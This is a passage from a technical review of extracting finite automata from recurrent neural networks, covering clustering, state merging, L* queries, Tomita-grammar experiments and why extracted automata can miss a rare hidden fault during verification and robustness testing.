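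His second argument is that the choice of groups affects the kind of machine that extraction finds. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. If we collect such sequences from points moving at many different speeds, no DFA can recognise exactly the resulting language, because it would have to count arbitrarily long runs. The language is context-free, the next class up in the standard hierarchy. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, a higher class. Kolen blames the "researcher's bias" for this difference, because the motion is the same in both cases.

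He accepts that this may not matter to an engineer who trains a network only to get an automaton and then discards the network, but in verification the network stays in use.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mirror the states of the smallest DFA for that computation. In such a network, the groups are a real feature. But the theorem assumes that the network performs a finite-state computation, and a tester who doubts the network cannot assume this.

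### Experiments on the Tomita grammars

Most experiments use seven simple languages over {0, 1} that Tomita proposed in 1982. Researchers know the correct DFA for each language, so they can check whether extraction has found it.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
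| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any of the four runs may be empty | 5 |

Grammar 4 is the language of P.

Wang and colleagues tested Kolen's claim that extraction depends on initial conditions. They used second-order networks, in which each input symbol has its own weight matrix for updating the hidden state. For each grammar they drew ten random initial hidden states and trained a separate network from each, on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They then extracted a DFA with every k from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per grammar, and counted an extraction as successful if the DFA classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% on grammar 1, 50% on grammar 3 and 75% on average. Except on grammars 1 and 2, results with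 k below 8 were poor and varied widely. With a large enough k, the initial state made little difference.

This shows that training tends to produce hidden states that k-means can separate, wherever the network starts. It only partly answers Kolen, whose argument is about nearby hidden states within one trained network. Wang and colleagues changed the starting point before training, so each change produced a different network. They also chose languages that small DFAs can recognise. A tester with an unfamiliar network doesn't know how many states an automaton would need to match it, or whether any finite number is enough.

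Even the successful DFAs were not always correct. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, the extracted DFAs shown have one or two more states than the true ones, because they encode the three-symbol minimum length of the training strings. They therefore misclassify some shorter strings, which the test set did not include.

The networks' failures on long strings matter more for verification. After 40 rounds of training on grammar 4, which excludes strings containing 000, one network scored 1.0 on test strings of up to 15 symbols but less than 0.01 on 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols. The DFA extracted from it scored 1.0 on the long strings. Only about six in 100 million random 200-symbol strings avoid 000. If these scores are ordinary accuracies, the network accepted almost every long string that it should have rejected, while its DFA rejected them all. A tester who checked only the DFA could have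 concluded that the network never accepts a string containing 000, although running the network on one random 200-symbol string would almost certainly have revealed the error.

An extracted DFA can misclassify some short strings and still be more accurate than its network on long ones. Wang and colleagues trained networks with only nine hidden neurons on grammars 3 and 4, and both classified every short test string correctly. The extracted DFAs classified only 93% and 98% of those strings correctly, but made fewer errors than the networks on longer strings.

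### Other kinds of network

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with five architectures of roughly equal size on each grammar. Besides second-order networks, they tested:

- Elman networks, which use the simple update σ(W·h + U·x + b)
- multiplicative-integration networks, which multiply the contributions of the hidden state and the input instead of adding them
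- LSTMs
- gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of LSTMs

All five gave high success rates on grammar 1. Grammars 5 and 6 are the hardest in the set because changing any single symbol of an accepted string means the network must reject it. On these two, extraction found correct DFAs only from the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks. Elman networks did worst on most grammars.

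A plausible explanation for this pattern is that the next state of a DFA depends jointly on the current state and the next symbol. Multiplying their contributions expresses this directly, whereas an Elman network has to produce the same effect through its nonlinearity. But a low success rate could mean either that the network didn't learn the grammar or that extraction failed on a network that had. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the extracted automaton with the network itself.

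### Accuracy, success rate and fidelity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, who also use extracted automata to judge robustness, define three measures. Accuracy is the share of test strings that the automaton classifies as the grammar requires. The success rate is the share of extraction attempts in which the accuracy is 100%. Fidelity is the share of test strings on which the automaton A and the network R give the same answer:

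fidelity = (number of test strings x with A(x) = R(x)) / (number of test strings).

Fidelity is the most relevant of the three measures for verification, because the other two compare the automaton with the intended language, not with the network. Fidelity is automatically 1 when the automaton and the network are both perfect on the test set. To get a more informative comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of four training strings, trained the networks on the altered data and extracted DFAs with k = 20.

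| Network | Fidelity on grammar 3 | Fidelity on grammar 4 | Fidelity on grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Elman | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative integration | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GRU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The figures come from a single trial. Wang and colleagues attribute the low values for multiplicative integration to its sensitivity to noise in the training data. But the networks still classified at least 99% of strings correctly, so most of the disagreement must come from errors in the DFAs. Fidelity also rose as k increased from 6 to 30, which suggests 20 groups were too few. Multiplicative integration had been one of the two best architectures for extraction on the hardest grammars.

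A fidelity of 1 on a test set doesn't prove that the automaton and the network agree on any particular string outside it. If the test strings are fresh random draws, the bounds from the previous section limit how often the two disagree on strings from the same sampler, but the remaining disagreements could include every string that violates the property.

High fidelity can also be trivial. An automaton that rejects every string agrees almost perfectly with a network that accepts very few strings, and it passes every inclusion check.

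### The hidden fault after extraction

Suppose a tester records N's hidden states on 4,606 strings from the fair sampler. The sampler's strings average 19 symbols, so this gives nearly 90,000 vectors. The chance that any of the strings begins with twenty 1s is about 1 in 600, so almost certainly none of the vectors comes from the part of the hidden-state space that contains the fault. Extraction then returns P at best, and the product search finds no bad pair. The fidelity between P and N under this sampler is about 99.999996%.

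The sampler that tends to repeat symbols would include about eight strings with the complete trigger, but extraction would probably still miss the fault. N's smallest DFA has 28 states, so extraction with k below 28 cannot reproduce N. The majority rule can also remove the fault. Suppose N's hidden states pass through groups A, B and C on the way to the fault. Reading 0 in C then leads to an accepting group about eight times and to the rejecting group well over a thousand times. The rule drops the eight moves, which makes the accepting group unreachable, and minimisation deletes it.

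More groups may not help either, for the reason Kolen gave. N's hidden states after nineteen and twenty 1s must differ, because only the second leads N to accept if 000 follows. But they could be 0.001 apart if each of the next three updates enlarges the gap tenfold. Grouping by distance would put them together, although they are different states by definition.

The grid search would fail even sooner. With q = 3, the hidden state after a single 1, (0.12, 0.08), lies in the same cell as the initial state, (0.10, 0.10), so the search would add a loop from that cell to itself and never process a second 1.

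### Keeping the rare transitions

Discarding minority transitions makes extraction tolerant of noise, but it also makes extraction miss rare faults. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, handle conflicts more carefully. If a group has two or more destinations for the same symbol and each occurs often enough, they train a classifier to split the group. They drop destinations that occur less often than a chosen threshold, so whether eight faulty moves are kept depends on that threshold.

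Ginn and colleagues extract transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. They train Elman networks with a penalty on weight matrices that stretch differences between hidden states, which works against the sensitivity Kolen described. On real data for inflecting words, the transducers' accuracy ranged from 38% for Tagalog to more than 99% for Chichewa. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer matched the 86.5% accuracy of an expert's transducer but needed 280 states instead of 30. Accuracy at converting spelling to pronunciation was below 60% in every language tested. One reason is that the networks read from left to right, while the sound of the c in "cat" or "cent" depends on the letter after it. All these figures compare the transducers with correct answers, not with the networks' outputs.

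State merging first builds a tree with one state for each recorded prefix, which gives far too many states, then merges states whose hidden vectors are similar. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used this method in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* to obtain faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars, and found that more data helped.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to infinite alphabets whose symbols are vectors of real numbers. The user divides the possible inputs into a finite number of classes. Each transition of the lattice automaton has a box, which gives a range for each coordinate and covers the inputs recorded there. Each state has a similar box for its hidden vectors. The algorithm merges two states if both accept or both reject and the centres of their boxes point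 in nearly the same direction.

Merging widens the boxes but never discards a recorded transition, so the automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. However, merging can cause false alarms. In the worked example, the centres of B and C differ in direction by only about four degrees. If the algorithm merged them, the merged state would keep both the loop and the exit on 0, so the automaton would wrongly accept 000 by following the loop.

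Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars and on a new version in which numbers from −10 up to 0 replace the symbol 0 and numbers from 0 to 10 replace the symbol 1. Fidelity was 100% on all fourteen languages, with no false alarms and no wrong rejections. These corrected results replace those in the workshop version. The automata have the sizes listed in the table of grammars, minus one state wherever the DFA needs a permanently rejecting state. However, dividing the inputs at zero turns each new language back into its binary original. Real measurements rarely have such a convenient boundary, and a poor division could hide differences that affect the network's behavior.

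The guarantee also covers only the recorded sequences. If the trigger is not among them, the lattice automaton can still reject it, and N can then pass verification when it should fail.

### Automata during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, used extraction to study how a network comes to behave like a finite automaton in the first place. Their network had 100 hidden units and learned to report whether the number of 1s in a string was odd. They trained it on all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. Instead of choosing k, they treated two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors.

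At first the automaton had few states and gave random answers. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorisation. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton became finite, and the network suddenly gave correct answers on much longer strings, which tests confirmed for lengths up to 10,000. The final automaton had many redundant states, but minimisation reduced it to the two that the task requires. 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and both states in every pair required the same outputs on all continuations in the data.

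The merging depended on the training conditions. When there was too little data or the initial weights were too large, the network still fitted its training set perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of length 100. The boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. Random tasks defined by automata with up to seven states gave similar results.

If merged hidden vectors were exactly equal, they would stay equal under the same inputs. Once every transition led back to a known vector, extraction would prove that the automaton matches the network on strings of every length. With a tolerance of 1%, the vectors are only close, so Kolen's objection applies again. A proof would then also have to show that the network's updates never make these small differences large enough to change an answer.

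## Using an automaton to judge robustness

Researchers who test image classifiers usually assume that a small change to a picture does not change its correct label, so any change in the network's answer is an error. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) applies the same standard to text: the classifier must give the same label to a string and to every version of it with at most k characters inserted, deleted or replaced. *AdaptDel* (2025) describes certificates that hold with high probability for a similar requirement. This standard suits a film review with a typing error, but it can be wrong for a formal language. For example, the language of strings that do not contain 000 includes 1001 but not 1000, which differs only in its last symbol, so a network that accepts both gives a stable answer but misclassifies 1000.

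Image classifiers can fail in this way too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that provably keeps its original label on 87% of test images when every pixel changes by up to 0.4. They altered images within that limit until people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images that an algorithm had altered and on 12% of those that people had altered. They also prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself. A robustness test therefore needs a source of correct labels as well as a distance.

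In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang and colleagues use a DFA to provide the correct labels. They call a network robust at a string if it correctly classifies every nearby string with the same correct label, and they call any such nearby string that it misclassifies adversarial. The DFA can label millions of altered strings quickly, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had to ask people about each image.

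### Average edit distance

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Wang and colleagues extend this to the distance between the strings a grammar accepts and those it rejects. For length N, they define

D^N = ½ × (mean distance from an accepted string to the nearest rejected one + mean distance from a rejected string to the nearest accepted one),

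where all the strings have length N. The average edit distance of the grammar is the limit of D^N as N grows.

Grammar 1 accepts only 1s, so the only accepted string of length 8 is 11111111, and one substitution is enough to make it a rejected string. Each of the 255 rejected strings needs one substitution for every 0 it contains to become accepted, which is 4.02 on average. The mean of 1 and 4.02 is 2.51.

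| Grammar | D^N at length 8 | D^N at length 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.75 |

The figures first appeared in a comparison of five architectures by Wang and colleagues, who counted only substitutions. If insertions and deletions also counted, the values for grammar 2 would be lower. For example, 01010101 is eight substitutions away from 10101010, but only two edits away if we delete the first 0 and add a 0 at the end.

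Wang and colleagues sort the grammars into three classes by average edit distance, which is infinite for grammars 1, 2 and 7, greater than 1 for 3 and 4, and exactly 1 for 5 and 6. They regard a small distance as a sign that a grammar is complex, because a network must then react to very small changes.

Judged by the limit, grammars 3 and 4 also belong to the first class. Removing every 000 from a random string of 200 symbols takes about 14 substitutions, and this number grows in proportion to the length. The average edit distance of grammar 4 is therefore infinite, and the same is true of grammar 3 for a similar reason. They differ from grammars 1, 2 and 7 only in that the distance grows more slowly at short lengths.

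### Why only three grammars

Wang and colleagues tested robustness only on grammars 3, 4 and 7 because, they explain, almost every string one edit away from an accepted string is rejected in the other four. For grammars 2, 5 and 6, every such string is rejected. For grammar 1, the only accepted strings one edit away have one 1 more or one fewer. With almost no altered strings to classify, nearly any network would get a perfect score.

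This reason applies only to accepted strings. Grammar 5 rejects a 200-symbol string with odd numbers of 0s and 1s, and still rejects it after any single insertion or deletion. A test that started from rejected strings could have used all seven grammars.

### The algorithm

For accepted strings, the test has five steps:

1. Draw T strings of length N that the network and the DFA both accept.
2. For each one, generate every string within edit distance d. Wang and colleagues set d = 1.
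3. Discard the altered strings that the DFA rejects, because their correct label has changed.
4. Run the network on the others. If it rejects any of them, count the original string as a failure and move on to the next one.
5. Compute the adversarial accuracy γ = 1 − (number of failures)/T.

For rejected strings, the two labels swap roles. The published listing divides by N instead of T in the last step. This must be a misprint, because with 100 strings of length 200 the printed formula could never give less than 0.5, and one of the reported values is 0.04.

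The string 1001 has 13 neighbours at edit distance 1. Three of them (0001, 1000 and 10001) contain 000, which grammar 4 does not allow, so the algorithm discards them. A network that is robust at 1001 must accept the other ten.

A binary string of length n has n neighbours by substitution, n + 2 by insertion and one by deletion for each run of equal symbols. A random string of 200 symbols has about 100 runs, so it has about 500 neighbours, few enough to try them all. With an alphabet of 26 letters there would be about 10,000, and with two edits instead of one, a binary string would have roughly 100,000. Wang and colleagues also list the difficulty of computing edit distance as a limitation and call the problem NP-hard. However, the standard method for two strings takes time proportional to the product of their lengths, and this test doesn't need to compute edit distances because it generates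 the neighbours directly.

Drawing the original strings can be harder. Random 200-symbol binary strings so rarely avoid 000 that finding 100 that do by flipping coins would take well over a billion attempts. For *MLRegTest*, a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) instead draw accepted strings of a given length from the DFA. They weight each symbol by the number of accepted strings it leaves possible, so every accepted string is equally likely. Choosing evenly among the symbols that can still lead to an accepted string would distort the sample. In a language over 64 letters where every string must contain aa, for example, the pair would nearly always appear at the very end, where the sampler has no other choice.

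### Results on long strings

Wang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of at most 16 symbols and tested them on strings of 200. They used the true DFA for each grammar, although they call it an extracted DFA in the listing. Each of the 30 trials used 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings, and the table shows the average adversarial accuracy.

| Grammar and starting strings | Second-order | Elman | Multiplicative integration | GRU | LSTM |
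|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, accepted | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4, accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7, accepted | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues found no adversarial strings for the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks. The Elman network's score of 0.04 on grammar 3 means that about 2,880 of the 3,000 accepted strings had at least one neighbour that it wrongly rejected. They repeated the test with strings of length 100 to 200 and concluded that the Elman network does not generalise to long strings.

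The Elman network may still classify most of the neighbours correctly, since a string counts as a failure if the network misclassifies even one of its hundreds of neighbours. Suppose 200 neighbours of each string keep their label, and the network misclassifies each of these with a probability of 1.6%, independently of the others. The chance that it classifies all 200 correctly is 0.984²⁰⁰, or about 0.04.

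Average edit distance doesn't predict these results well. Grammar 7 belongs to the supposedly simplest class, but three of the five networks had adversarial strings on it, while every score on grammar 4 was 1.00. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks overfitted grammar 7 because it accepts so few strings.

A network also has few chances to fail on grammar 7, because a typical accepted string of length 200 has four runs and 406 neighbours, only 14 of which share its label. For grammar 4, more than 400 of about 515 neighbours do. Grammar 7 accepts only about 1.3 million strings of length 200, so a tester could measure adversarial accuracy on accepted strings exactly, without sampling. This would mean running the network on all four million or so accepted strings of lengths 199 to 201.

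### What a perfect score guarantees

If the 3,000 strings in a row of the table are independent draws and none fails, the zero-failure bound limits the failure rate to about 0.1% with 95% confidence. However, an entry of 1.00 could include up to 14 failures, because the table rounds to two decimals. The bound also covers only strings of length 200 that come from the same sampler and that the network already classifies correctly.

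This last condition matters because a network can be robust around its correct answers and still be wrong about most strings. A network that accepted everything would have an adversarial accuracy of 1.00 on accepted strings. The tester would notice the problem only when looking for rejected strings to start from, because the network would classify none of them correctly. Reports of adversarial accuracy therefore need to include ordinary accuracy on strings of the same length.

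Robustness at every string would be a much stronger result than robustness at a sample. Any string without 000 can be built from the empty string by single edits that never create 000, first inserting 1s until the length is right and then changing some of them to 0s. A network that accepted the empty string and was robust at every string it correctly accepted would therefore accept every string that grammar 4 allows.

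The neighbours that the algorithm discards are often the hardest to classify. In *MLRegTest*, van der Poel and colleagues built test sets of string pairs that are one edit apart and have opposite labels. Across all the networks they tested, including transformers, accuracy on strings of 20 to 29 symbols fell from 94.4% on random strings to 78.1% on these pairs. On strings of 31 to 50 symbols, it fell from 88.8% to 73.4%. On the longer pairs, simple recurrent networks scored 66.2% and GRUs 84.6%. A network that gave both strings of every pair the same answer would score 50%. The robustness test of Wang and colleagues would miss such errors if it started from the correctly classified string of the pair, because it never checks whether the network changes its answer when the correct label changes.

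This affects N, the network that wrongly accepts strings beginning with a trigger of twenty 1s followed by 000. When P is the judge, a test that starts from accepted strings can't expose the fault, because it discards every neighbour that contains 000. The fault can be found by starting from rejected strings, such as one that begins with nineteen 1s and 000 and is therefore one insertion away from the trigger. About one random 200-symbol string in 247,000 has a neighbour that sets off the fault, compared with one in 8.4 million that begins with the trigger.

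A test of 3,000 rejected strings would therefore have about a 1.2% chance of finding the fault, and it would run N about 1.5 million times. The same number of runs on fresh random strings would have about a 16% chance. Trying every neighbour examines one string thoroughly, but it is less effective for a fault like this one because most edits to a long string come after the first 23 symbols and can't complete the trigger.

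### An extracted automaton as judge

For the Tomita grammars, the true DFA is available, so every adversarial string found with it is a definite error by the network. Outside such benchmarks there is often no true DFA, and Wang and colleagues propose substituting one extracted from the network's hidden states. They conclude that for certain networks, these DFAs are accurate enough for this purpose. But they point out that when an extracted DFA is used to judge robustness, the procedure examines how faithful the DFA is to the network.

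A disagreement then shows that either the network or the DFA is wrong, but not which. If both are wrong in the same way, the test misses the error. A DFA that matched the network on every string would give it a perfect score, however bad the network was. If extraction from N produced the full 28-state automaton, the fault would count as correct behaviour. But if extraction missed the fault and returned P, the DFA would be correct and the test could still find the fault.

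An extracted DFA is therefore useful for judging robustness only if extraction removes the network's errors. It did in Omlin and Giles's experiment, where the recommended DFAs were far more accurate on long strings than the networks. At least 99.5% of the disagreements between the two must have been errors by the networks. However, they could measure the difference in accuracy only because they knew the correct language.

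Extraction is unlikely to remove an error that comes from the training data. Suppose every training string that contains 000 also ends in 0. The network might learn to reject only strings that contain 000 and end in 0, and the DFA extracted from its hidden states would then follow the same rule. Both would accept 0001, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

Errors by the DFA can also give a good network a low score. In the earlier calculation, a 1.6% error rate on 200 neighbours reduced adversarial accuracy to 0.04. A perfect network would get the same score if each accepted string had 200 neighbours that should be rejected and the DFA wrongly accepted each of them with probability 1.6%. The algorithm would then count the network's correct rejections as failures. Wrong rejections by the DFA would not lower the score, because the algorithm discards those neighbours, but they could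 hide errors by the network.

In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) measured how much extracted DFAs vary when the same kind of network is trained from ten different random seeds. On languages of balanced brackets, which are not regular, the accuracy of DFAs from clustering often had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, but only 0.5 to 3 points for second-order networks. GRUs classified the brackets best, but second-order networks yielded more accurate DFAs, so a more accurate network doesn't necessarily yield a better DFA for judging robustness. Dave and colleagues extracted five DFAs from each network by clustering and kept the one that did best on a validation set. That requires correctly labelled strings, which a tester could also use to check the network directly.

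Khmelnitsky and colleagues also use learned automata to certify robustness, but their automaton represents the network, and they state the required property separately. They can then confirm or rule out a suspected violation by running the network on the string. When the automaton represents the correct answer instead, running the network again can't do this, and someone has to find the string's true label another way.

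## Learning an automaton by questioning the network

Kolen objected that clustering compares hidden vectors by distance, although by definition two strings lead to the same state only if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same answer. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, which uses this definition directly. When applied to a network, L* runs it on chosen strings and groups the strings by the answers, without looking at the hidden states.

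L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton, the hypothesis, accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it doesn't, the reply includes a counterexample, which is a string that the hypothesis misclassifies. Here a counterexample reveals an error in the hypothesis, not necessarily in the network.

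### The observation table

L* keeps the answers in an observation table, where every row and every column has a string as its label. A cell holds the answer for the row's string followed by the column's string. The upper rows are strings that may lead to different states. The lower rows extend each upper row by each symbol of the alphabet. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, give the two conditions that the table must meet before L* can build a hypothesis:

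- The table is closed if the answers in every lower row also appear in some upper row. If they don't, a transition would lead to a state that is missing, so L* moves the lower row up.
- The table is consistent if any two upper rows with the same answers still match after the same symbol is added to both strings. If they don't, the two strings belong to different states, so L* adds a column that separates them.

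Each distinct pattern of answers in the upper rows then becomes a state. A state is accepting if its answer for the empty string is yes. The state for row s moves on symbol a to the state whose answers match those of row sa. When an equivalence query returns a counterexample, L* adds that string and all its prefixes as upper rows and repairs the table again.

L* can't run on an infinite alphabet because its table needs a row for every one-symbol extension. The method of Slimi and colleagues needs no queries and can run on an infinite alphabet.

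### L* on the running example

For N, the network with the hidden fault, the table starts with the empty string as its only upper row and its only column. The lower rows are 0 and 1. N accepts all three strings, so the first hypothesis has one state and accepts every string.

Suppose the equivalence query returns 000, which N rejects. L* adds the upper rows 0, 00 and 000 and their extensions. In the single column, 0 and 00 have the same entry, because N accepts both. But adding a 0 to each gives 00, which N accepts, and 000, which it rejects. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds a column for 0. The empty string and 0 still have the same entries, but adding a 0 to each gives 0 and 00, which differ in the new column. L* therefore adds a column for 00, and the table is complete.

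| Row | followed by nothing | followed by 0 | followed by 00 | State of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 0 | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| 00 | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 000 | no | no | no | 3 |
| 1, 01, 001 (lower rows) | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 0000, 0001 (lower rows) | no | no | no | 3 |

The second hypothesis is P, the DFA for strings without 000. The table's 27 cells represent only 19 different strings, so 19 short runs of N and one counterexample were enough to reach P.

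P is still the wrong automaton for N. If the equivalence queries always returned a shortest counterexample, the next one would be twenty 1s followed by 000, and the third hypothesis would have 27 states. That hypothesis would contain the fault but would treat 01 like the empty string, as if the trigger could start again after 01. One more counterexample, a 0 followed by twenty-one 1s and 000, would lead to N's 28-state automaton. In general, each counterexample adds at least one state, so learning a language whose smallest DFA has n states takes at most n equivalence queries.

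### Where the equivalence query fails

Running the network once answers a membership query, but there is no comparable way to answer an equivalence query. If the hypothesis rejects every string, answering the equivalence query requires deciding whether the network accepts any string, and Bollig proved that no algorithm can decide this for every RNN.

For finite machines, testers have a partial solution called the W-method. As *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains, it derives a finite set of test strings from the hypothesis, and any black box that passes them all is equivalent to the hypothesis if it has no more states. This guarantee doesn't cover N, which has 28 states and would pass the tests derived from P, which has only 4. The standard extension for k extra states tries every string of up to k + 1 symbols from each state. With 24 extra states, it would try about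 67 million strings from each of P's four states, and for a real RNN nobody knows what k should be.

Membership queries alone don't help much either. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers a language that contains a single unknown string of n binary symbols. Trying strings one by one can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each "no" answer rules out only one string. For a string as long as N's trigger, including the 000, that is about 8.4 million queries.

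Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and proved the algorithm's guarantees for the executable code. Their proof separates two assumptions that the older theory combined. If all counterexamples are genuine and the language is regular, L* terminates with an automaton no larger than the smallest correct one. The automaton is guaranteed to be correct only if the equivalence query also never accepts a wrong hypothesis.

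A network can satisfy the first assumption, since one run confirms any proposed counterexample. The substitutes for equivalence queries give up the second.

If L* reaches k states using only genuine answers from the network, no DFA with fewer states can match the network, even if learning stops early. This holds because any two states of a hypothesis come from strings that the network answers differently when some continuation is appended to both.

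### Comparing the hypothesis with a partition

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer the equivalence query with a second model of the network. They divide the hidden-state space into regions and treat each region as a state, as Omlin and Giles did with grid cells. But they start with a single region and split it only when the network's answers require a split. To check a hypothesis, the procedure goes through these steps:

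1. Follow every symbol in the network and the hypothesis at once, starting from the initial hidden state. Continue from a hidden vector only if its region is new.
2. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on a string along the way, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
3. If two strings w₁ and w₂ reach the same region but different states of the hypothesis, find a suffix s on which those two states give different answers. Run the network on w₁s and w₂s.
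4. If the hypothesis is wrong about either string, return it as a counterexample. Otherwise the network also distinguishes w₁ from w₂, so split the region and start again.
5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

A suitable suffix always exists in step 3, because L* only proposes automata in which no two states are equivalent. To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the vectors on both sides. Each split adds exactly one region, however many numbers the hidden state contains, whereas a grid with q = 2 would divide even a 50-number hidden state into 2⁵⁰ cells.

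Suppose P is the hypothesis for N, and the hidden vectors are those from the clustering example. The empty string and 0 both land in the only region, but they lead to different states of P, 0 and 1. Appending the suffix 00 to each string distinguishes these states, because P accepts 00 and rejects 000. N does the same, so the hypothesis is right on both strings and the partition is too coarse. The procedure then splits the region to separate the two hidden vectors, (0.10, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.10).

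A few more splits separate all of P's states, and the search then ends without a conflict. Like the grid search, it stops after a single 1, so it never reaches the fault.

Agreement between the two models doesn't prove that either is right, as Weiss and colleagues point out. Both models are built from the same small set of strings, and they can share an error on strings outside that set. But a rejected hypothesis is definitely wrong, because the network classifies at least one string differently.

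The danger is greatest at the start, when the hypothesis for N has one state and the partition has one region, so step 3 can't find a conflict. Because N accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, the procedure would accept an automaton that accepts every string. Weiss and colleagues guard against this by supplying one accepted and one rejected string to check at every equivalence query. They also make the first split much finer than the later ones, cutting along about ten coordinates of the hidden state.

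### Results on random languages

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, tested the method on 180 networks. They generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. For each DFA they trained three LSTMs and three GRUs with layer sizes of 50, 100 and 500, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction.

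When a group of ten networks averaged 100% accuracy on its test sets, the extracted DFAs also had an average fidelity of 100%, rounded to two decimals, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. The hardest group was the smallest LSTMs trained on ten-state languages. These networks were only 91% accurate, and their automata averaged 68 states, with fidelity between 88% and 92%.

Clustering did about as well on GRUs that had learned five-state languages, but on the LSTMs its average fidelity ranged from 65% to 98%. The grid method often ran out of time after 500 seconds. In some groups, its automata had about 100,000 states by then but still lacked transitions for most long strings.

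Without the initial precautions (a fine first split and a check on 100 short random strings), the procedure usually accepted the first hypothesis, and average fidelity fell to between 54% and 75%. So the refinement step alone doesn't explain the good results.

Random strings alone were enough for easy languages. L* recovered all seven Tomita grammars when Weiss and colleagues replaced the partition with up to 1,000 random strings per query. This took about ten seconds per grammar, compared with less than one second for the refinement method.

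The partition mattered more for balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. A random string over these 28 symbols hardly ever contains nested, correctly balanced parentheses, so random tests rarely reveal that an automaton handles only shallow nesting. Both methods had 400 seconds for each of two networks.

| Network | Deepest nesting, refinement | Deepest nesting, random strings | Fidelity, refinement | Fidelity, random strings |
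|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8 | 2 | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| LSTM | 8 | 3 | 99.98% | 94.19% |

The fidelity figures were measured on the networks' training strings. Refinement found most counterexamples within ten seconds, and they usually contained only nested parentheses, such as ((())). For the LSTM, the random search took 231.5 seconds to find its third counterexample, a 24-symbol string full of irrelevant letters.

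### Misclassified strings behind perfect test scores

Some of the counterexamples were strings that the networks had misclassified. In the 2018 experiments, three networks with 100% accuracy on their training and test sets accepted strings that they clearly should have rejected.

| Task | Network | Training / test strings | Wrongly accepted | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 40,000 / 2,000 | 25.net, 5x.nem, 2hs.net | no @ |
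| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere | LSTM | 20,000 / 2,000 | aca11, blw11 | 2 to 5 missing |
| Simplified JSON lists | GRU | 20,000 / 2,000 | [0,F | no closing bracket |

The search found 25.net in under five seconds. In 400 seconds, random sampling produced no counterexample for the email network beyond the one supplied at the start, and clustering returned an automaton that rejected everything.

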